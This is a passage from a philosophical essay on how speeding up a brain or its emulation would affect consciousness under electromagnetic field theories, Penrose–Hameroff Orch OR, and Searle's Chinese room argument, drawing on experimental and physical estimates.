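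### Pockett's patterns and the boundary problem

The neuroscientist Susan Pockett identifies experiences with spatial patterns in the electromagnetic field. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, she regards consciousness as an epiphenomenon, meaning it has no effects of its own. Her theory doesn't require fields to influence neurons, but it has the awkward consequence that when a woman says her tooth hurts, her pain plays no part in causing her to say so.

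Like Hunt and Schooler, both theorists have to explain where one mind ends. McFadden accepts that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, but answers that the effects of a neuron's firing fade rapidly with distance. That fading has no sharp cutoff, though, whereas a person's experience seems to have a definite edge.

In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the field's topology, or how it is connected, could create the edge of a conscious experience. If the field were divided into topologically separate regions, each could support its own unified experience. This would give minds sharp boundaries, but researchers would still have to find such regions in a brain and show that they match what the person experiences.

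### Do fields affect neurons?

Ephaptic coupling is the influence that neurons have on one another through electric fields instead of synapses. *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects* (Shifman and Lewis, 2017) explains that researchers have generally assumed it is negligible in most of the brain, because fields are diffuse and don't target particular cells.

In *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) applied electric fields to slices of ferret cortex that produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. Fields as weak as 0.5 mV/mm affected the waves. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* reports that constant fields of 0.5 to 4 mV/mm made the waves more frequent, and that alternating fields matched to the slice's own rhythm made them more regular. Each neuron's voltage changed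 only slightly, but the field acted on many connected neurons at once.

Fröhlich and McCormick then recorded each slice's activity and used it to control the field in real time. A field like an intact brain's strengthened the waves, while a field of the opposite polarity disrupted them. Ole Paulsen, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* that the disruption was the important result, because it suggests that the tissue's own field normally helps synchronise its activity. But the applied field was simpler than a real brain's, and a thin slice is very different from an intact brain.

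Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, studied individual neurons in slices of rat cortex. They created an electric field by passing an alternating current through a fine pipette near each neuron, and blocked the synapses with drugs so that any effect had to come from the field. The field changed the voltage across the membrane by less than half a millivolt, too little to make a resting neuron fire. When they injected current to make the neuron fire a few times a second, the field didn't change the number of spikes, but it did change their timing, making spikes more likely at a particular point in the field's cycle. When they recorded from four neurons at once, a slow field shifted the spikes of all four towards the same point.

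At 1 Hz, a field of 0.74 mV/mm was enough to shift the spikes detectably. At 30 Hz, it took about 5.6 mV/mm, slightly more than the brain normally produces. The evidence is therefore weakest for gamma rhythms, which theorists most often connect with consciousness. Small shifts might still matter when many neurons fire together. *The goo that binds us* reports that fields of 1 to 5 mV/mm shift spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is 4 to 12 percent of a 40 Hz cycle.

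Fields can also carry an influence where there are no synapses. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) found that slow waves in one column of cortex affected the rhythm of a neighbouring column even though no synapses connected the two, as long as the columns' layers lined up.

Evidence from living brains is less direct. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember a target's location for 750 milliseconds and then look there. Using several statistical methods, they concluded that the field guided the neurons more than the reverse. According to MIT News, they had previously found that the field represented the remembered information more reliably than individual neurons did.

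However, nobody changed the field in these monkeys, and Pinotsis and Miller calculated it with a model from the electrodes' voltage recordings. The field's greater reliability isn't evidence of control either. The average opinion in a large crowd changes less from day to day than one person's opinion, even if nobody in the crowd knows the average.

### Influence is not experience

The slice experiments make a good case that fields as strong as the brain's own can affect when neurons fire, but this doesn't support the claim that the field is conscious. Blood flow also affects neurons, and few people conclude that experience is located in the blood. Fröhlich and McCormick also found their effects in tissue behaving as though in deep sleep, when brain waves are large and people often report no experience. McFadden could reply that such regular waves contain too little information for consciousness,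 which is how he explains the loss of consciousness in epileptic seizures. That is reasonable, but it means that a strong field that influences neurons isn't enough for consciousness.

A computational functionalist can accept all this evidence. Pinotsis and Miller tested for ephaptic coupling by adding a term for the voltage outside the cells to equations for the activity of groups of neurons. A programmer could make the same change to an emulation. If fields affect a person's thoughts, an accurate emulation has to calculate the fields as well as the signals at synapses.

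### Scanners and split brains

A person can still think inside a hospital scanner, whose magnetic field is more than a trillion times stronger than her brain's. This is an objection to the idea that experience is a field, since other fields should then disturb it. McFadden cites Pockett's reply that ordinary external fields don't significantly change the brain's own waves, presumably because their strength and frequency don't match. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* adds that the fluid around the brain conducts electricity well, which helps protect the brain. Magnetic pulses designed to affect neurons do alter perception and thought, as predicted both by McFadden's theory and by theories on which only neurons matter.

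The reply also suits McFadden better than Pockett. He can say that the scanner's field doesn't count because it doesn't change how the brain's field influences neurons. But if an experience simply is a spatial pattern in the field, as Pockett holds, the scanner drastically changes the total pattern, and Pockett needs another reason to ignore that change.

Split-brain patients raise a different problem for field theories. After surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, these patients sometimes behave as if they had two minds, although the halves are still side by side in the same field. McFadden answers that the field is too weak to carry information across the gap by itself, and that chains of synchronised neurons normally relay the information through the corpus callosum. This explains the patients' behaviour, but it also means the field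 needs the neurons to unify the mind, which weakens the original argument for preferring fields.

### Two computers, one program

A computer's electromagnetic field depends on its wires, voltages and layout. Suppose two chips run the emulation of the woman in the simulated house at the same speed. One stores the voltages of her neurons along its left edge, and the other scatters them across the chip. The program goes through the same states on both, but their fields differ, and neither resembles the field of her original brain. If experience depends on the field's form, the two runs could come with different experiences, or none, even though their steps and speed are identical.

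McFadden doesn't expect consciousness from any conventional computer, whatever its complexity, design or speed. On his view, raising the clock rate would make the chip's field fluctuate faster but wouldn't make the woman conscious. In 2020 he also counted it as evidence that computers showed no sign of general intelligence. It is much harder to say now that they show none, although intelligent behaviour needn't involve experience.

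McFadden does think engineers could build a conscious machine that computes with fields. His example of such computing is a chip from the University of Sussex. Researchers there started with random circuits and, over 5,000 generations, kept and varied those that best told two musical tones apart. The final chip worked well, but some of its essential components were not wired to the input or output. McFadden concludes that they were interacting through electromagnetic fields. More recently, in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, he emphasises that each source's location matters as well as its frequency, because the field's geometry carries information.

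To speed up such a machine without changing its behaviour, engineers would have to redesign it rather than just make its signals change faster. When two wires influence each other through an electric field, the current that one induces in the other is proportional to how fast the voltage changes. If the signals ran ten times faster, the induced current would be ten times greater, and parts that had barely affected each other might begin to interfere.

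### The speed of light stays the same

Speeding up a living brain would preserve its field much better, at least at first. If a small source produces a current *I* in tissue with conductivity σ, the voltage at a distance *r* is approximately

*V* = *I*/(4πσ*r*).

The formula contains only the current at the present moment, so if the brain's currents go through the same sequence 1,000 times faster, the voltages do too.

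The strength of the electric field depends on whether the fluid around the neurons speeds up too. Moving the same ions in a thousandth of the time makes *I* 1,000 times greater. In a whole-system speed-up, ions in the fluid also move 1,000 times faster in response to the same push, so σ rises by the same factor and *V* doesn't change. If only the neurons sped up, a field of 1 mV/mm would become 1,000 mV/mm, about 200 times the brain's normal maximum. The magnetic field depends on the current, not on σ, so it would be 1,000 times stronger in both cases, though still far weaker than the Earth's.

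The formula works because changes in a field cross the brain almost instantly compared with the brain's rhythms. Light travels the length of a human brain in about 0.6 nanoseconds, while one cycle at 40 Hz takes 25 milliseconds. Put another way, the wavelength is enormous. It equals the speed of light divided by the frequency, so at 40 Hz in a vacuum it is

300,000,000/40 = 7,500,000 metres, or 7,500 kilometres.

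Speeding up the brain raises the frequency, but nobody can raise the speed of light, so the wavelength shrinks.

The wavelength is also shorter in the brain than in a vacuum because electromagnetic waves travel more slowly in tissue, according to *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*. The earlier figure for grey matter was up to 47 kilometres per second. This speed normally changes with frequency, but in a whole-system speed-up the tissue's ions and molecules respond faster by the same factor that the frequency rises. A 40,000 Hz wave in tissue sped up 1,000 times therefore travels at the same speed as a 40 Hz wave in ordinary tissue.

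| Speed-up | Frequency of a 40 Hz rhythm | Wavelength in a vacuum | Wavelength in equally fast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 Hz | 7,500 km | 1.2 km |
| 1,000 times | 40,000 Hz | 7.5 km | 1.2 m |
| 1 million times | 40 million Hz | 7.5 m | 1.2 mm |
| 1 billion times | 40 billion Hz | 7.5 mm | 0.0012 mm |

At a million times normal speed, the vacuum wavelength is still 44 times the length of the brain, so the field at one end would lag behind a source at the other by only about 2 percent of a cycle. At a billion times, 23 wavelengths would fit inside the brain. The fields from groups of neurons firing in step, which reinforce one another everywhere at normal speed, would then reinforce one another at some points and cancel out at others, so the overall field would change in form as well as speed.

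In tissue, the wavelength shrinks to the length of the brain at a much smaller speed-up, about 7,000, and the field's form across the whole brain starts to change before that. Patterns a millimetre or two wide would survive considerably greater speed-ups. The change to the whole-brain pattern matters less to McFadden than to someone who identifies experience with that pattern, because he already relies on neurons to carry information over long distances.

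For modest speed-ups, these theories can allow the same experience in less clock time. Beyond some point, the experience should change or break up, even if every neuron still fires in the right order. The limit depends on the size of the brain compared with the wavelength, so engineers could avoid it by making the brain smaller. At 1,000 times normal speed, they could preserve the field's form by shrinking the brain to a thousandth of its length, or 0.17 millimetres. An emulation that included the field would have no such limit, because changing the clock rate speeds up its simulated light along with everything else. McFadden would object that simulated light isn't a real field.

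It is less clear how long an experience would feel if it were a field, because a field changes continuously and has no natural steps to count. McFadden describes consciousness as what the brain's information feels like from the perspective of the photons that carry it, and says that no time passes for a photon between its emission and its absorption. Taken literally, this gives no way to say that one pain feels longer than another. It is also bad physics, because relativity doesn't give a photon a perspective in which to measure time. McFadden would do better to measure felt duration by how much the field changes. An hour of field activity compressed into 3.6 seconds could then still feel like an hour.

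A mind-only speed-up would also weaken the reply about external fields. A brain running 1,000 times faster than the world around it would have gamma rhythms near 40,000 Hz, a frequency at which Japan broadcasts a radio time signal, so McFadden could no longer say that the signal's frequency was wrong. The signal probably still wouldn't disturb the person's thoughts, because away from the transmitter it is far weaker than the fields that affected Fröhlich and McCormick's slices.

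## What would make conscious moments come faster in the Penrose–Hameroff theory?

In orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, constants of nature limit how fast a mind can run. In its original version, how long a conscious moment takes to form depends on gravity and on how much matter is involved.

### From superposition to experience

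In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more locations. According to the Schrödinger equation, a superposition changes smoothly and predictably. But when someone measures where the particle is, they find it in only one place, which the equation doesn't predict. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wave function, and they disagree about whether it really happens and what causes it.

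Penrose thinks gravity causes it. Mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places would put space-time in a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that this is unstable and ends by itself, even if nobody measures anything. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate that it lasts on average

τ ≈ ħ/*E*,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. *E* is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a solid object in two places, it is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their gravity, starting with both in the same place. A lone electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

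Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide, built from a protein called tubulin. A neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose propose that a conscious moment forms like this:

1. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set the states of its tubulins.
2. Many tubulins enter superpositions, which shift their atomic nuclei by about the width of a nucleus. The superpositions become entangled, so they form a single quantum state that can extend across many neurons.
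3. This state carries out a quantum computation while isolated from its surroundings.
4. After a time of about τ, the whole state collapses. Each tubulin takes on a definite state, which influences whether its neuron fires.

Penrose and Hameroff claim that this collapse is a moment of experience. They think that collapses happen throughout nature, each with a faint, meaningless "proto-conscious" experience, but that only organised and isolated collapses produce consciousness. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, object that the theory doesn't explain which collapses would feel like seeing red, or why.

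### How much matter does a moment need?

Hameroff and Penrose took 25 milliseconds as the length of a typical moment, because gamma rhythms often run at about 40 cycles per second. The formula then gives

*E* ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

This is about enough energy to lift a hydrogen atom a quarter of a micrometre. (Another passage in their paper gives 10⁻²⁹ joules, which doesn't fit the formula.)

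Penrose and Hameroff estimate that a displaced carbon nucleus contributes an energy of *Gm*²/*a*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *m* is the nucleus's mass and *a* is its radius. That comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a 25-millisecond moment needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. They estimate that this takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which would come from 20,000 neurons if 0.1 percent of the tubulins in each neuron take part.

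Neuroscientists have estimated that a conscious state involves 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because Hameroff and Penrose assumed the 0.1 percent figure. If they had assumed 1 percent, their result would have been 2,000 neurons.

The table extends their calculation to other durations:

| Time to collapse | Energy (joules) | Tubulins | Neurons, if 0.1% of tubulins take part |
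|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 8.4 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 40,000 |
| 25 microseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ | 20 million |

Moments that come 1,000 times faster therefore need 1,000 times as much energy. The formula does not include how fast neurons fire or how fast a processor runs.

Moving the nuclei farther apart also increases *E*, but not by much. If a nucleus is a uniform sphere and its two positions don't overlap, its contribution is

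(*Gm*²/*a*)(6/5 − *a*/*d*),

where *d* is the distance between the positions. This is 0.7 *Gm*²/*a* when the two spheres just touch and can never exceed 1.2 *Gm*²/*a*, however far apart they are. Most of a thousandfold increase would have to come from extra mass.

### Heightened states

Hameroff and Penrose apply this reasoning to Tibetan monks, who have shown gamma rhythms of 80 cycles per second while meditating. If each cycle is a conscious moment, the monks have twice as many as usual, which by the formula takes twice the energy. Hameroff and Penrose say this would involve either twice as much of the brain or, more appropriately, only √2 times as much, because *E* depends on the square of the mass. If so, making conscious moments come a thousand times faster would take about 32 times as much of the brain.

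The square rule applies to a lump of matter that moves farther than its own width. When each nucleus moves only by about its own width, the nuclei's contributions mostly add up. Hameroff and Penrose's tubulin counts follow this additive rule, since a moment 20 times shorter takes 20 times as many tubulins.

They also suggest that experience is more intense when *E* is larger. If so, the monks would have more intense moments as well as more of them. A worm with 300 neurons might have a dull moment of experience less than once every few seconds, perhaps only once a minute. If a person's moments came 1,000 times faster, each would involve far more of her brain and might be far more intense, so she wouldn't just have her usual experiences in less time.

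### Moments as beats

The 2014 paper also proposes a different source for the 40 moments per second. Collapse times are random, as in radioactive decay. If they average 25 milliseconds, about 14 percent will exceed 50 milliseconds and about a third will be under 10. It is hard to see how such irregular events could produce a steady rhythm.

Hameroff and Penrose therefore suggest that conscious moments might be beats between much faster oscillations in microtubules. If one oscillation runs at 10,000,000 cycles per second and another at 10,000,040, their combination swells and fades 40 times a second, like the sound of two guitar strings slightly out of tune. The superposition might then need to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a collapse that fast needs a much larger *E*, and they estimate it would involve about a billion neurons, or 1 percent of the brain.

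Hameroff and Penrose describe all their estimates as extremely rough. Scaling up the number of tubulins for a 25-millisecond collapse gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for a collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds, while they mention 10¹⁸.

If conscious moments are beats, they can come faster without extra mass. Raising the second oscillation to 10,040,000 cycles per second would give 40,000 beats per second, and a collapse time of 10⁻⁸ seconds would still be far shorter than each beat.

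### Speeding up a brain

Suppose that all the ordinary processes in a living brain ran 1,000 times faster, but the same nuclei moved by the same distances. In the original version of the theory, *E* would be the same, so each conscious moment would still take 25 milliseconds, and an hour would contain no more of them than before. During each one, the brain would do as much as it used to do in 25 seconds.

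A sped-up mind might even have no conscious moments. Collisions with surrounding molecules would also happen 1,000 times faster, so the superposition would have to survive 1,000 times as many. Otherwise it would collapse at random, which Hameroff and Penrose don't count as consciousness. For the moments to keep pace without added mass, gravity would have to be 1,000 times stronger. The Watt governor had a similar problem, but an engineer could solve it by shortening the governor's arms.

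Conscious moments would be easier to speed up in the beat version. If all the oscillations ran 1,000 times faster, the difference between their frequencies would rise from 40 cycles per second to 40,000, so the beats would also come 1,000 times faster. But the superposition would still have to last its full 10⁻⁸ seconds in a faster environment.

Even with a reliable count of conscious moments, we couldn't tell how long an hour feels, for the same reasons as with frame counting in animals. In the 1970s, Benjamin Libet found that people needed up to 500 milliseconds of brain activity to become conscious of a stimulus, but seemed to experience it as occurring about 30 milliseconds after it began. Hameroff and Penrose suggest, as an explanation, that quantum effects let an experience refer backwards in time, so its apparent timing needn't match an outside clock.

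### Why a faster computer wouldn't help

A programmer could add microtubules to the emulation of the woman in the simulated house. The program would calculate ħ/*E* for her simulated tubulins, wait that long in simulated time and then select an outcome. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would do this 40,000 times a second. But these superpositions would be numbers in memory, and no nuclei would actually be in two places at once. The real particles in the chip would keep entangling with their surroundings and collapsing at random, whatever program the chip was running. According to the theory, this might produce flickers of proto-consciousness, but nothing like the experience of eating breakfast.

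A functionalist can reply that the simulated collapses play the same role in the woman's mind as real ones would. But Campero and colleagues classify quantum objections as claims about a system's physical implementation, so pointing out that the algorithm is the same doesn't answer them.

Penrose also argues against the functionalist's starting point. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't consist of following rules. He thinks it also depends on an outcome of collapse that no computer could calculate. If he is right, an emulation might not even reproduce the woman's behaviour.

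Critics usually reply that we can see the statement is true only if we know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules that might describe their own reasoning. There is also no equation for Penrose's uncomputable choice, and the current formula treats the time of each collapse as random.

A quantum device could be conscious on this theory, but only if it displaced enough mass, organised its superposition to carry meaningful information, and kept the superposition isolated until gravity ended it. Quantum computers usually fail the last condition, because their engineers end each computation by measuring the result. Running a quantum device's operations faster wouldn't shorten its conscious moments.

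The 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei needed for a 25-millisecond moment weigh about 8 billionths of a gram. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) describe experiments that put vibrations involving an estimated 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into superposition, but only for about 10⁻¹² seconds. On Hameroff and Penrose's assumptions, a superposition of that much carbon would have to last about a millisecond, a billion times longer, before it collapsed.

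### Can a superposition last in a brain?

The brain is warm and wet, so water molecules and ions constantly collide with its microtubules. Each collision can leave a trace of which state a microtubule is in. The superposition then spreads into the surroundings, and the microtubule itself stops behaving as if it were in a superposition. This process is called decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that a superposition in a microtubule decoheres in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and a neuron that is both firing and not firing does so in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A 25-millisecond conscious moment would need the microtubule's superposition to last about 250 billion times as long.

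Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a different model. Tegmark considered waves travelling along a microtubule in a superposition of positions 24 nanometres apart. Orch OR requires separations about 10 million times smaller, which decohere more slowly. According to Hameroff and Penrose, the corrected decoherence time is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds.

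The objection to Tegmark's model is fair, but even 10⁻³ seconds is 25 times too short for the original version of the theory. The correction is also disputed. *Quantum Models of Mind* used two other models of how a microtubule interacts with its surroundings and got 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. The first is within a factor of ten of what the beat version requires, but the second is far too short.

Some experiments suggest that quantum effects in microtubules can last for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. In one experiment described by Ma and Wang, energy from absorbed light spread about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, which is hard to explain with classical physics alone. But this happened outside a living brain, and energy spreading over a few nanometres is very different from a superposition of nuclei across a billion neurons. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review,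 concludes that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism.

### The underground search for radiation

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi proposed much the same collapse formula before Penrose did. He also described collapse as the result of a constant random jostling of all matter. This jostling should make charged particles give off faint radiation, so his version is easier to test than Penrose's.

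Donadi and colleagues, who included Diósi, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy that blocks almost all cosmic rays. In about 62 days, their germanium detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 predicted from known radioactivity. The expected number of extra events was

(1.8 × 10⁻²⁹)/*R*₀³,

where *R*₀ is the width, in metres, over which a nucleus's mass is effectively spread. Penrose's method of determining *R*₀ gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for germanium, which predicts 144,000 extra events. The combination of Diósi's jostling and Penrose's *R*₀ is therefore wrong. If Diósi's account is right, *R*₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, and the XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised this limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

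A larger *R*₀ is bad for Orch OR because it reduces *E*. When nuclei move by much less than *R*₀, *E* is inversely proportional to the cube of *R*₀, so with a larger *R*₀, a moment of the same length needs far more tubulins. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) discusses a calculation by Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and others that puts the requirement at 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, or about 4 million brains.

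McQueen agrees that this refutes a version of Orch OR, but points out that nobody had defended that version. Penrose doesn't think collapse jostles particles. He suggests that it works retroactively, so that afterwards the particle has always been in roughly one place. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, agree that the experiment didn't test the formula τ ≈ ħ/*E* by itself. Three of them, including Diósi, were on the 2021 team.

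Penrose's version has not been ruled out, partly because it makes fewer predictions. He has no detailed equations for collapse, so nobody can calculate what else it should cause. A direct test would be to put a small object into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and his collaborators proposed doing this with a mirror weighing about a billionth of a gram, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds, but isolating the mirror well enough remains very difficult.

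The spread of nuclei could be a problem even without radiation. In their count, Hameroff and Penrose treat a carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, although they acknowledge great uncertainty about how smeared out nuclei are. If nuclei in microtubules are as spread out as those in the germanium detector, they are about 2,000 times wider than this. By the same cube rule, a 25-millisecond moment would then need more than 10²⁰ tubulins, which exceeds Ma and Wang's estimate of about 10¹⁹ in a whole brain.

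### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff thinks anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. If so, drugs that stabilise microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Ma and Wang report that rats given one such drug, epothilone B, before the anaesthetic isoflurane were slower to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Researchers found broadly similar effects in mice given other drugs that act on microtubules. Surgical patients who had received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that stabilise microtubules, also responded differently to inhaled anaesthetics.

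Wiest (2025) argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that evidence of this kind shows inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules, as Orch OR predicts. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* adds that decades of research on receptors and ion channels haven't fully explained how anaesthetics work.

The animal experiments suggest that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work, but they don't show that the reason is quantum. Microtubules also support neurons and carry supplies inside them, so a drug that stabilises them could change how a neuron responds to an anaesthetic without any quantum effect. The evidence from patients is weaker still, since people who have had chemotherapy differ from other patients in many ways.

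Measuring the quantum effects directly would be more informative. In test tubes, anaesthetics have shortened the distance that light energy spreads along microtubules. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a 2026 proposal, predicts that anaesthetics also weaken the collective fluorescence of microtubules, more so at higher doses, and that the effect reverses when the anaesthetic is removed. Larger effects from stronger anaesthetics would support Hameroff's account of anaesthesia.

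It still wouldn't show that gravity ends the superpositions, or that more mass makes conscious moments come faster. Hameroff predicted in 1998 that people would perceive and respond more quickly when more neural tissue is involved. In 2014, he and Penrose described the prediction's status as "not very clear", because it is so hard to estimate how much tissue a perception involves.

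## Does the slowness of the Chinese room matter?

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that even a program that answered questions as well as a person does wouldn't understand anything. Some critics suspect that his example, the Chinese room, seems mindless partly because it would be extremely slow. If slowness could prevent a machine from having a mind, that would count against the step count view.

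### Searle's argument

Searle imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He looks up their shapes in a rule book written in English and passes back the symbols it specifies. He doesn't know that the people outside are asking questions, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

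Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape, not by meaning.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Manipulating formal symbols is not enough to produce meaning.

Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough by itself to produce a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the room is supposed to support.

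One reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that the man's head would then contain two minds, only one of which speaks English, but Searle finds this absurd.

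In another reply, which closely resembles the case of the woman in the simulated house, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

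Searle distinguishes simulating a process from duplicating its causal powers. A simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a program that simulates digestion can't digest a pizza. He adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this to an electric engine, which needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast but doesn't have to burn petrol. Silicon might have the right powers, but if so, it would have them because of its physics and not because of the program.

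### How slow would the room be?

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At one second per operation, the man would take about 32 million years to work through one second of brain activity. The woman's one-hour breakfast would take him more than eight times the age of the universe. A program that only answers questions might need far fewer operations, but he would still be far too slow to hold a conversation.

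Searle also imagines a gym full of people working in parallel, each doing the job of one part of a neural network. If there were one person for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and each performed one operation per second, a second of brain activity would take a little over three hours. Searle thinks the gym understands no more than the room does, because one person can eventually carry out any computation that many people can do in parallel. But that person would take longer to reach the same answers.

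### Dennett's fast and slow twins

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the slowness matters. He discusses *Flatland*, a Victorian novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone objected that a flat brain couldn't work because its connections couldn't cross. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at junctions, like cars at traffic lights, so a flat brain could have any pattern of connections. But it would be slow, and he argues that a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to protect itself isn't intelligent in any practical sense.

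He then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. Dennett says we may therefore call the fast machine a mind and refuse to call the slow one a mind. He doesn't think a mind appears above some critical speed. If the world also slowed down a million times, the slow machine would do just as well.

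Dennett suggested that only organic brains might be fast enough. If neurons use their own molecules to compute, electronic chips might be too slow to match them. He admitted that this was speculative, and reported Rodolfo Llinás's objection that computing with molecules would save no time overall, because the signals would take too long to spread through the cell. Even so, he was ready to bet that any robot as clever in real time as C-3PO in *Star Wars* would have an organic brain controlling it. The bet looks worse now that a single AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second and computers converse fluently in Chinese without much delay. However, Dennett's bet was about controlling a body as well as talking.

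Searle replied, in correspondence that Dennett quotes, that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant." He distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce behaviour, and thinks that a robot could behave perfectly and feel nothing. Dennett objects that nobody could then find out from the outside whether anyone else had a mind. This objection raises a serious problem about evidence for Searle, but it doesn't show that a machine becomes conscious by reacting quickly.

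Dennett also has to give up part of the view Searle was attacking, because if a program must run fast enough to control a body, its formal rules aren't sufficient for a mind. Searle makes the same point against people who want to connect the room to a robot's cameras and arms, arguing that they have already accepted that symbol manipulation isn't everything. Dennett can accept this, because he suggests that the "right program" could mean one that runs at the right speed. This resembles Ritchie and Klein's proposal that a deadline can be part of a computational task.

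### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland offer a different comparison. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, imagine someone using an argument like Searle's in the 1860s against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not enough, by themselves, to produce luminance.

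To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be light.

Maxwell could reply that the man is waving the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, the same factor by which the man in the Chinese room lags behind a brain. The critic would be wrong to answer that frequency is irrelevant because the room already contains everything the theory says light needs. The critic's third premise sounded plausible only because people in the 1860s knew so little about light, and the Churchlands think that Searle's third premise also depends on our ignorance, in this case about the mind.

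The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubt that machines of this kind will ever think, because such machines had done badly at tasks like recognising objects. The brain does these tasks quickly by using millions of pathways at once, and it was still faster than computers even though signals travelled about a million times faster in computers than in brains. The Churchlands use the luminous room only to show that Searle hasn't proved his third premise.

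Paul and Patricia Churchland report that Searle considers speed strictly irrelevant, since a slow thinker would still be a thinker. In his own article, Searle answers that they have misunderstood strong AI, his name for the view he rejects. Its defenders claim that anything running the right program must think, because thinking is nothing more than running that program. This is a stronger claim than that a computer might turn out to think, as light turned out to be electromagnetic. Searle also points out that symbols, unlike electromagnetic radiation, have no physical powers of their own.

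The two rooms do differ, because waving a magnet faster changes its physical effects, while following a rule book faster doesn't change the rules. But a computer running a program is also a physical object whose states cause one another. Searle would say that machines running the same program share only the formal program, because their physical details vary. A functionalist would say that they also share a pattern of cause and effect, and that this pattern is what matters.

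### What slowness could show

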